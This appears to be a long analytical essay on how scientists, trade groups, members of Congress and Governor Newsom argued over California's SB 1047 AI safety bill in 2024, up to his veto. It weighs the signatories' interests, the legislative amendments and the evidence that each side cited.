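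The signatories included Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, and Rob Keele, head of legal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* also named Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and publicly criticised it.

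Tech.co counted 113 names and cited a breakdown by the San Francisco Standard. Thirty-seven signatories then worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The other 76 included former employees, people at companies that had not opposed the bill, and people who signed anonymously.

The 37 are the most informative group on any of the lists, because they contradicted their employers. They had reason to be careful. According to Tech.co, OpenAI had made departing employees agree never to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned, a practice it dropped after a public outcry. The 37 stood to gain one thing from the bill, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, but they could have supported that provision alone.

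Their letter also bears on the dispute about whether anybody could test models for dangerous capabilities. The UC signatories had called such testing unscientific. People inside the companies, some of whom would have known how the tests worked, thought companies could run them well enough to base safeguards on the results. But many supporters of the bill worked on safety, so they may have had more confidence in the tests than their colleagues in other roles.

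The thirty-seven were also a small fraction of those companies' thousands of employees. Most of the rest may have disagreed with the letter, feared for their jobs, or never seen it. A few AI company employees signed the letter urging a veto. One was the OpenAI researcher Lukasz Kaiser, one was from Google, and three besides LeCun were from Meta.

### Claims to speak for the field

LeCun claimed that the "overwhelming majority of AI scientists" agreed with Li. The lists of signatories neither support nor refute this. Nine professors were on the letter he signed and an unknown number were behind the UC statement, against 29 on the academics' letter, but thousands of AI researchers signed nothing. Testing his claim would have required choosing a sample of researchers without regard to their views, describing the bill to them accurately, and asking whether they supported it. The description would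 have mattered a good deal, because the bill's text kept changing that summer and prominent scientists were getting it wrong.

On the day of the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stressed that Hinton and Bengio were the "top two most cited AI researchers of all time". Their citation counts are good evidence that they shaped deep learning, which makes their opinions about where the technology is heading worth hearing. The counts are much weaker evidence about how likely a terrorist is to use a model, or whether a negligence standard would change a company's behaviour. Highly cited researchers also disagreed with each other. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with both men for the same body of work, opposed the bill.

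In the same statement, Wiener said "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill. His office named Hinton and Bengio as supporters but did not say which scientists had helped write it.

The statement also cited a survey. According to Wiener's office, 70 percent of AI researchers thought AI research should give safety a higher priority, and 73 percent had "substantial" or "extreme" concern that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups. The office did not name the survey, give its size or reproduce the questions, so readers of the statement could not check either figure.

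Even if both figures were right, they would not show support for SB 1047. A researcher can want more work on safety and still think the bill would impede it, as Gonzalez did when he told Newsom that safety research depended on open models. The second figure doesn't separate supporters from opponents either, since someone who fears dangerous groups may prefer policing those groups to passing the bill. The survey does undercut some opponents' cruder claim that only a fringe worried about misuse. Travis Porco, who signed the veto letter, asked Newsom to ignore "these doomsayers who have no evidence". If 73 percent of researchers were seriously concerned about dangerous groups, the concern was common in the field.

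Supporters did have polling on the bill itself, but it covered voters and technology workers, not AI scientists specifically. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill. Wiener's office said technology workers backed it even more strongly than the general public. That group includes web designers and database engineers, most of whom have no more experience testing AI models for weapons knowledge than the general public.

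### The opponents' interests

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who favoured the bill, wrote about its opponents' financial interests in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024). He pointed out that Li's essay in Fortune had not mentioned Andreessen Horowitz's stake in World Labs, and accused her of "parroting" the firm's arguments. His complaint about the omission is fair, because readers would have wanted to know about the investment, just as they would want to know about the help Bengio had from Wiener's office, which Fortune did disclose.

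The bill posed little threat to World Labs itself, because training a single covered model would have cost more than two-fifths of the $230 million it had raised. Li's investor, Andreessen Horowitz, had more at stake. Lovely noted that the firm also owned part of OpenAI and that one of its founders, Marc Andreessen, sat on the board of Meta. Both OpenAI and Meta could expect to train covered models. Li also had reasons to oppose the bill that were unrelated to World Labs. She ran a university institute, and her complaints about students and public-sector AI follow naturally from that job.

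LeCun's position was plainer because he worked for Meta, though he signed the veto letter only as a professor at New York University. Lovely quotes him as writing that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." This makes more sense as a prediction that Meta would stop publishing models on which startups relied than as a description of the bill, which would have placed legal duties on Meta and none on nearly all startups. LeCun was unusually well placed to make that prediction, since his employer could make it come true.

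Stoica signed as a Berkeley professor, without mentioning his company, Databricks. The UC signatories were more open about what they stood to lose, and called their perspective "researcher-centric". They also stood to gain from the bill's CalCompute cluster.

### The supporters' interests

Critics looked hardest at Dan Hendrycks. He directed the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and he advised xAI. Goldman reported that the centre received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them regard an AI catastrophe as one of the most important things to prevent. Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote "EA just doing EA things" in response to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to the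 movement, including some organisations that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had funded.

Hendrycks did not answer Fortune's request for comment, but he had told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". In these remarks, Tan dismissed the bill's supporters because of who funded them and Hendrycks dismissed the investors because of what they invested in, but neither man addressed any of the bill's provisions.

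The tie to effective altruism differs from an investment, because a foundation earns no return when a law passes. But an organisation that exists to prevent AI catastrophes has reason to consider them likely, since its grants and its staff's jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Effective altruists also signed the academics' letter, most prominently the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who helped found the movement.

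Like LeCun, Anthony Aguirre signed under a university title, appearing on the academics' letter as a professor of physics at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He was also executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, and in that role he condemned the "furious lobbying against the bill" in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024). The letter's organisers noted that titles were for identification only and that people signed in a personal capacity. Still, a reader counting academics on both sides would have taken Aguirre and LeCun for disinterested professors.

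Some critics accused supporters of seeking profit. Jan Alberts, who gave no occupation when he signed the veto letter, wrote that supporters had "set up their own companies to benefit from it", but he named no company or person. A business that tests AI models could have gained from the bill's yearly audits, so any supporter who owned one would have had reason to disclose it.

Other signatories saw the bill as regulatory capture, in which large companies welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Shivani Mitra, chief executive of Nous Research, called it "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies". The companies' positions fit this claim poorly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post by a supporter of the bill, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it and xAI supported it. The post also counted Anthropic as an eventual supporter, though Brice reported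 that the company had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. Musk's endorsement, which he called a "tough call", invited suspicion because xAI was a younger company trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, but the bill would have applied to xAI too once it trained a large enough model.

### What an interest shows

A speaker's interest matters most when listeners have to take his word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that SB 1047 would stop a large company from publishing its models, and an executive of that company predicts that it would. He would say so 95 times in 100 if it were true, but also 70 times in 100 if it were false, because he wants to avoid the cost of the bill. His prediction should therefore raise the reader's estimate to only about 58 percent. An equally informed observer with nothing at stake might make the same prediction 90 times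 in 100 if it were true and 20 times if it were false, so her prediction should raise the estimate from 50 percent to about 82 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a biased witness's testimony is still evidence, though weaker than a disinterested witness's.

A person's financial interests matter much less when anybody can check the claim. Li would have been just as wrong about the size threshold without Andreessen Horowitz's investment, and that investment does not make her point about liability for misuse false. Supporters who understated the attorney general's powers were also wrong, whichever foundation paid their salaries.

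It is also hard to tell whether people's interests shaped their opinions or their opinions led them to those interests. Hendrycks may fear a catastrophe because he runs an organisation devoted to preventing one, but he is at least as likely to run it because he fears a catastrophe. Andreessen Horowitz may have influenced Li, or her existing belief in open research may have made her an attractive investment. Former employers are an even poorer guide to people's opinions. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that Hinton and Li had both worked for Google. Google opposed the bill, but only Li agreed with the company.

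## How did legislators and members of Congress use the scientists?

Politicians on both sides mostly relied on the scientists' reputations. Assembly staff and Senator Wiener cited Hinton and Bengio, while the California Chamber of Commerce cited Li and the UC statement. The Democrats in Congress who led the opposition cited research papers, which supported their case less than they claimed. Anthropic influenced the August amendments more than any scientist who signed a letter did. The bill passed every vote, though opposition grew over the summer.

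### What the Assembly's staff concluded in June

Before a committee of the California legislature votes on a bill, its staff write an analysis that explains the text and presents arguments from each side. In their analysis for the 18 June hearing, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) also said they wanted to set the record straight on SB 1047, which they wrote had generated "commentary, consternation, and misconception". They called its requirements "not onerous", arguing that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million and asked for risk assessments that developers already claimed to perform. They added that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, so open-source programmers could "rest easy" about kill switches in their downloads.

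The staff cited Hinton, Bengio and Russell for letters they had signed in 2023, before SB 1047 existed. Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither letter is much help to a legislator judging a state negligence law. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also signed the one-sentence statement, and his company opposed SB 1047.

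No scientist who opposed the bill appears in the analysis. The staff took the arguments against it from the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. The 19 registered opponents were mostly trade associations, including one for land title companies. The 39 registered supporters included AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research, student groups at Harvard and MIT, and a large service workers' union.

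The staff were less sure of the danger than the people they cited. They thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and said models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless. The June text made the original developer responsible for any version of its model that someone else fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing needed for a model to be covered. The staff conceded to opponents that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across that range, though a few pages earlier they had told legislators that the requirements were not onerous. They proposed letting a new state body adjust the threshold from 2027.

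They also took up two of the Chamber of Commerce's complaints. One was that developers had to claim the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities before training, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, which made the bill stricter by leaving every developer of a covered model with the full set of duties.

Its other complaint was that the exceptions to full shutdown were hard to interpret. The committee rewrote the definition to cover the training of a covered model, the model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The wording was clumsy, and a hasty reader could take "a covered model" to include every copy. Still, the limit to derivatives a developer controlled entered the bill about seven weeks before Li warned in Fortune that developers might delete other people's models.

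### Names in press releases

When the Assembly passed the bill, Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a press release that quoted Hinton at length. Hinton said that 40 years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress, and that the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". In the same release Wiener called the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure". The two descriptions suited both legislators worried about the risk and those worried about the cost to industry. The release also announced that Bengio had published his Fortune article "today", although it had appeared nearly two weeks earlier. Wiener's staff had probably reused a paragraph from an earlier release.

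The California Chamber of Commerce used Li the same way. The day after her essay appeared, it published a summary with her nickname in the title, *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Later that week, it combined her essay, the UC statement and a letter from a member of Congress in an article headlined "CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill". The UC signatories had written as researchers, whereas CalChamber's own objections were about penalties, liability and the checks that cloud companies would have to run on customers.

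In a joint letter of 6 September asking Newsom to veto the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies gave an outdated account of it, accusing Wiener of demanding "unrealistic guarantees" and imposing liability "regardless of culpability". The final text required reasonable care, so a court would have had to decide whether a developer was culpable.

Other trade groups also cited experts. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists individual opponents, including a machine learning researcher and a genomics researcher. NetChoice (2024), which represents internet companies, and seven other organisations told Newsom that the harms were "entirely theoretical", and appealed to "the latest independent academic research". The source for that phrase was apparently ScienceDaily, a website that republishes universities' press releases.

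### Lofgren's first letter

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' science committee. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August, the day of the professors' letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She did not name any of the scientists who had taken sides. She mainly argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", so legislators were writing duties around tests and standards that did not exist. She also thought the bill neglected existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and would lead developers to stop publishing models. She supported CalCompute and the protection for whistleblowers.

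Two of her statements about the text were wrong. She wrote that the bill required firms "to adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, but the June text said that a developer "shall consider applicable guidance" from them. She also wrote that developers would have to add kill switches and that no entrepreneur would build on a model somebody else could turn off. Li had made the same mistake a day earlier, though the Assembly's staff had already corrected it in June.

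Lofgren claimed that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, citing a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much risk open-weight models add beyond what people can already do with existing tools. For biological weapons, cyberattacks and several other kinds of misuse, they concluded that the research was insufficient to tell.

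This supports Lofgren's sentence as worded, but not her next step of treating the risks as hypothetical and turning to others. If few researchers have run a proper test, evidence would be scarce whether the danger is large or small. Kapoor and colleagues were also assessing open models of the kind already available, while SB 1047 concerned larger ones that nobody was known to have trained.

Lofgren's evidence on open models was better. A month earlier the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had advised the government not to restrict models with published weights for now, but to monitor them for emerging risks. Lofgren allowed that the danger might one day justify restrictions. The agency's advice counted against a bill that would have made publication legally riskier, but the bill's incident reports and published safety protocols would also have given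 the government more information for its monitoring.

She also pointed out that Meta had recently withheld its advanced multimodal models from Europe because of regulation there. This was a real example of a company holding back models over legal risk, which none of the scientists' letters had given. But Meta withheld them from only one market, and Lofgren was predicting that developers would stop releasing open models altogether.

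### Wiener's reply

Wiener (2024) answered her on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He said her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. He corrected her about the kill switch and pointed out that NIST had published a detailed draft on managing misuse risks in July, though he admitted that the final version was not ready. He wrote that waiting until standards were completely clear would mean never legislating. To address the harms she thought he had neglected, he listed nine other bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as sexual deepfakes, election disinformation and automated decisions. He added that some of the technology companies that opposed SB 1047 also opposed those bills.

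Wiener cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens. He also cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents, which identified weapons as a potential threat from their models. He did not mention Hinton or Bengio, who had written in support of his bill four days earlier. Esvelt and the companies were more relevant sources for the question Lofgren had raised, because a biologist knows which steps in making a pathogen are hard, and a company that has tested its own model has no commercial reason to exaggerate the model's usefulness to terrorists.

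Wiener had also changed the justification for the bill. In June the Assembly's staff had described it as a framework for oversight in the face of possible "human extinction", quoting a letter by current and former employees of AI companies. Wiener told Lofgren that existential risks of the "Terminator" kind were "not the focus of this legislation", which dealt with pathogens and attacks on power grids or banks. His description fits the bill's list of critical harms better than the staff's, although the list did include crimes by a model acting on its own.

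### The letters to Newsom and the Speaker

On 15 August eight Californian Democrats in the House, led by Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill, which the legislature had not yet passed. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They acknowledged that writing about state legislation was "somewhat unusual for us", as quoted in Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, they repeated Lofgren's point that the science was in its infancy and predicted that the bill would bring "very little public safety benefit". They also thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control what users do, since close control would invade users' privacy.

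Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" the next day. TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as 'ill-informed'* reported that she mentioned the concerns of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. Politico suggested another motive, because Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi denied it in an interview with the public broadcaster KQED, saying the matter had "nothing to do with elections".

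On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. This was the most heavily referenced of the letters from Congress. They credited Wiener with "great improvements" in the latest amendments but still found no "sound evidentiary basis" for the bill's core. To show how unsettled the science was, they wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked a report of "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. They cited a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

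Other researchers had found that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get bigger. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness often comes from the way the tests are scored. Suppose a model is given a sum with a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent as it grows. Its chance of getting all five right then rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. A test that gives credit only for fully correct answers shows a leap, although the model has been improving steadily.

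Lofgren and Eshoo misused this result. They conflated two studies, since the "sparks" claim came from a Microsoft paper about GPT-4, while Schaeffer and colleagues tested the older GPT-3 family of models. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not deny that larger models could do more. If abilities grow smoothly, a developer can predict a large model's abilities from smaller ones, which makes the testing that SB 1047 required more practical. And a criminal following a weapon recipe has to get every step right, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for the dangers the bill covered.

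Lofgren and Eshoo's other references added little to their case. They cited Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe for disagreement over what AI safety includes. Raji and Dobbe, who had studied real accidents, did want the field to pay more attention to the people and organisations around a system, but a broader idea of safety is no reason to put off regulation. Lofgren and Eshoo also wrote that the linguist Emily Bender had, in testimony to Congress, "directly contradicted" many of the bill's assumptions. She testified in October 2023, nearly four months before Wiener introduced the bill, so she cannot have been assessing its provisions.

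Their strongest argument did not depend on any of these papers. They wrote that the federal government should prevent people from making biological or chemical weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them, because a model supplies only knowledge. This is a serious alternative for weapons, but it does nothing about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which the bill also covered and which need no special materials. They also wrote that if California discouraged a release, somebody in another state could still publish the model online. Wiener had already answered part of this when he told Lofgren that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, but a developer with no business there could have published freely.

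Trade groups then repeated the lawmakers' arguments to Newsom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and a statement by Khanna, and NetChoice and its partners quoted the eight House members. In his late August mail, Newsom would have read several times that the science was immature, mostly from people who got that judgement from Lofgren.

### Encode Justice's reply to Congress

Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the House members shortly before the Assembly's floor vote with *Setting the Record Straight*, by Gandhi, its vice-president of political affairs. He called it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state, and reminded them that Congress could override California's law by passing a federal one. On the science of testing, he argued that leading companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models,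 and that the bill asked only for "reasonable care". The committee had adopted that standard on the day the eight members sent their letter, so Gandhi was partly defending a text they had not seen.

He answered the warning that companies would leave by quoting AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who has studied Silicon Valley's economy for decades and who later signed the academics' letter. She thought the region's companies would not move away over "a small burden of compliance". On this question she was a better authority than any computer scientist on either side.

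Elsewhere he was less careful. He wrote that AI systems "have already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons", whereas Wiener had claimed only that models were approaching a dangerous level. He also told the House members to listen "first and foremost" to Hinton and Bengio because they had laid the foundations of the field, which was also true of LeCun.

The members of Congress had said that they supported some of the bill's provisions. After the veto, another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked them to lead on passing such measures nationally, including protection for whistleblowers, as MacKenzie announced in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

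### Who got the August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill on 15 August to meet objections from critics, including, according to TechCrunch, Anthropic. In a July letter to Wiener, Anthropic had offered to support the bill if he changed it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes and interfere less with their precautions, and it objected to giving a new agency broad powers. The amendments gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for. The table compares the June committee text with the final text.

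| Subject | June 2024 | Final text | Critics who had objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face; UC signatories, indirectly |
| Regulator | A Frontier Model Division to review certifications, issue guidance and charge fees | No division; an existing agency writes the rules and a board approves them | Anthropic; CalChamber |
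| Yearly compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, without the perjury clause | Y Combinator; Andreessen Horowitz |
| Fine-tuned version becomes a new covered model | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million | Open-source developers |

Critics had misdescribed at least one of the provisions they got removed, the perjury clause. Y Combinator promoted the idea that programmers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* explains that perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. Wiener had made the same point before the clause was removed.

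Anthropic did not get every change it wanted, as the final text still let the attorney general seek a court order before any harm had happened. On 21 August Amodei told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain. Lofgren and Eshoo changed their positions less. They had welcomed the new requirement to publish safety information but thought there was too little evidence for any law of this kind, an objection Wiener could not meet by redrafting.

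The UC signatories might claim some credit for the change to a "reasonable care" standard, but Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had complained more specifically about the old wording, and Anthropic could offer an endorsement in return for changing it. No amendment is known to have come from a request by Hinton, Bengio, Li or LeCun.

One AI researcher, Dan Hendrycks, did shape the bill before the public argument began. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, many of the bill's specifics came from its three sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directed. Wiener had got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI.

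The coalition of opponents that included NetChoice complained that changes had turned CalCompute, which they thought might have helped researchers, into "a mere feasibility study", according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

### The votes

The Senate first passed SB 1047 in May, before any of the scientists' open letters, so the letters could not have influenced that vote. Li's essay, the professors' letter, the UC statement and Lofgren's letter to Wiener all appeared within a few days in early August, and each of the three later votes drew more opposition than the earlier ones.

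KQED reported an Assembly vote of 41 to 16, just reaching the 41 votes an ordinary bill needs. Later totals were 48 and 49, which suggests that members added their votes once the outcome was clear.

In the Senate, supporters fell only from 32 to 30 between May and August, while opponents rose from one to nine. Six more senators voted in August than in May, so most of the new opponents were probably senators who had not voted in May. The scientists may have influenced some of them, but so may Pelosi, Lofgren or the companies' lobbyists, who were all active in the same weeks. The amendments also complicate the comparison, because the senators who voted no in August were rejecting a milder bill than the one that had passed almost unopposed in May.

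## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and what part did the scientists play?

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it sorted AI models by cost and computing power instead of by their risks and uses. He named no scientist in his veto message, and he did not discuss open-weight models, liability or the shutdown duty, which had been Li's main subjects. He was already lukewarm about the bill in May, before the scientists published any of their open letters. AI companies, investors and senior Democrats later pressed him to veto it, but there is only circumstantial evidence that any of them determined his decision. The scientists' disagreement probably helped him defend the veto more than it led him to it.

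### The veto message

In his veto message to the state Senate on 29 September, Newsom (2024) described the debate as a choice between basing a law's threshold on "the cost and number of computations" behind a model and basing it on a system's "actual risks". He thought SB 1047 made the wrong choice. He argued that small, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill covered, which could leave the public with a "false sense of security". Large models would face "stringent standards" even when they performed "the most basic functions". He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

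Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reporters Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, who explained the objection with examples. A small model may help run an electrical grid or process medical records, while a large one answers customer service queries.

Senator Scott Wiener thought Newsom's reasoning contradicted itself. In a statement from his office, he summed it up as "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". But the two complaints are compatible. If a town set a speed limit only for vehicles above two tonnes, a motorcyclist could speed past the school while a lorry driver had to drive slowly on an empty road, and a resident could fairly call the rule both too lax and too strict.

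Newsom was right that the bill could miss a dangerous small model. SB 1047 would not have applied to a biology model trained for $5 million, whatever the model could do. But the veto left that model unregulated too, along with the large ones.

Newsom's complaint about basic functions was weaker. The bill used a model's size only to decide which developers had to assess their models for critical harm. The assessment itself, which Newsom did not mention, was about actual risk. A business that ran a customer service chatbot on someone else's covered model would have had no safety duties. Newsom was still partly right, because the developer of a large but harmless model would have borne the cost of compliance.

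A law based only on risk, regardless of size, would require testing every model, because nobody knows in advance which small ones are dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test for weapons knowledge costs $300,000, and that developers release ten large models and a thousand small ones in a year. Testing the large models would cost $3 million. Testing all of them would cost $303 million, mostly paid by the small developers whom the bill's opponents wanted to protect. Newsom's remarks about sensitive settings suggest another approach, regulating the hospitals, utilities and lenders that use models. Such rules could cover a careless power company but not a criminal attacking it, which was the case the academics had raised.

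On other points Newsom accepted much of what the bill's supporters had argued. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". He disagreed that California had no role in regulating national security risks, and wrote that a state law "may well be warranted" while Congress did nothing. But he added that such a law "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and that SB 1047 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

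He did not define that term. It probably means giving the same tests to successive models and projecting future scores. If three generations of a model scored 10, 25 and 45 percent on questions about making a pathogen, a forecaster could try to estimate when a later one would match a specialist. Researchers can gather such evidence before any disaster, so Newsom could consistently ask for it and refuse to wait for a catastrophe. But he did not say how much evidence would be enough, or why the tests that AI companies were already running fell short. The test records and incident reports that SB 1047 required would have supplied some of this evidence.

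### The message beside the letters

Newsom agreed with each camp on some points. The table compares his positions with the most similar arguments in that summer's letters, essays and statements.

| Newsom's position | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and computing power are the wrong test | The threshold exempted everyone except the largest companies | Li called the threshold arbitrary |
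| Small models may be as dangerous as large ones | None of their letters made this objection to the bill | Li feared that academic models would one day cross the threshold |
| A law should consider how people use a system | The academics asked what the "application" is when a terrorist uses a model | Ng and Ganguli wanted to regulate uses |
| The state should act before a catastrophe | The four professors thought the risks justified testing now | The UC signatories called the bill's benefits hypothetical |
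| California may need to act without Congress | The four professors pointed to gridlock in Washington | Lofgren and Eshoo wanted federal control of the materials for weapons |
| A law must rest on evidence and science | The academics noted that companies had already promised to run tests | The UC signatories called risk forecasting unscientific, and the veto letter asked for rules "grounded in evidence" |

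Newsom's worry about small models set him apart from both camps. Supporters had presented the exemption for small developers as a strength of the bill, and opponents had complained that it might not last. Assembly staff came closest to Newsom's point in their June analysis, where they noted that someone could cheaply fine-tune a model and make it less safe.

Newsom's veto message raised points similar to only two of Li's objections, that the threshold was arbitrary and that the bill neglected present harms such as deepfakes. He dealt with deepfakes by pointing to other bills he had signed. He also did not repeat opponents' mistaken claims about perjury and downloaded models. Two days before the veto, Brookings had urged him to judge the bill by its text, not by what its opponents said about it.

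Some of Newsom's wording matches the opponents'. According to CalChamber, Lofgren's letter of 7 August to Wiener expressed support for AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom's message contains the same phrase. He also called AI "a technology still in its infancy", while Lofgren had described the science of AI safety as "still in its infancy".

Two people rarely choose the same eight words by chance. Whoever drafted the veto message had probably read Lofgren's letter or something that borrowed from it, such as CalChamber's article, unless both drafters drew on an older document. The match doesn't show that Lofgren changed Newsom's mind, because an aide who already knew the decision could have taken the phrase from letters sent to the governor. Newsom also used the phrase to praise guidance on national security risks that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a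 federal body, was writing, not to criticise SB 1047.

Even people who disagree can use the same wording. Newsom wrote that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. That day the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, condemned the veto in a release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which gave the same figure and attributed it to Forbes.

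### Dreamforce

Newsom had talked about open source on 17 September, twelve days before the veto, at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom Fireside Chat with Salesforce Chair & CEO Marc Benioff* (2024) billed the event as a talk on AI, climate change and the state's business climate. Benioff, who interviewed him, is the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

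The fullest account of Newsom's remarks is TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He wanted regulation that "supports risk taking, but not recklessness", but thought this was hard to achieve with SB 1047 because of its "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and that "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?" He signed several bills against deceptive altered content on stage that day. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he called some of the AI bills before him "more surgical" than SB 1047.

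In these remarks, Newsom sounded much more like the scientists who opposed the bill than he did in his later veto message. Like the signatories of the letter urging a veto, he warned of a "chilling effect", but lawyers and lobbyists use that phrase so often that he may not have got it from the letter. He did not tell the audience which provision would deter open-source developers.

Newsom did not dismiss the bill's supporters. He spoke of a "deep sense of responsibility" to deal with some of the more extreme concerns, which he said even the technology's strongest promoters shared. TechCrunch's reporter also took him to mean that people had exaggerated how quickly the bill would disrupt the industry. But he worried about the effect of signing several "wrong bills" over a few years. He said, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that."

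Backstage, Newsom had listened to two leaders in the field argue about the bill. He told the Los Angeles Times that one said "absolutely" and the other "absolutely not", and that he took advantage of such opportunities. The newspaper did not identify them, so it is unclear whether either signed any of the letters. He also told the paper that with a bill like this, "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

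It is unclear why Newsom raised open source at the conference but not in his veto message. He may have thought the claim that the bill would harm open source was easy to attack, because Li had misread the shutdown duty when she made it. But he could have used the opponents' better argument, that companies might stop publishing model weights.

### The experts he appointed

The veto message did not mention the scientists, but the Office of the Governor of California named them the same day in a press release, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Its first sentence called Li the "godmother of AI" and said she would help lead California's work on guardrails for generative AI. The other two were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer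 Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. The three were to develop the "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" that Newsom had found missing from the bill.

Each of them gave a statement, and none mentioned SB 1047. Cuéllar wrote of "enormous benefits as well as real risks". Chayes wanted to support academic research and a strong "innovation economy" while protecting people from "bad actors and grave harms". Li wrote that "we need to depend upon scientific evidence" to decide how to encourage innovation and reduce risk. This was close to Newsom's condition for a new law.

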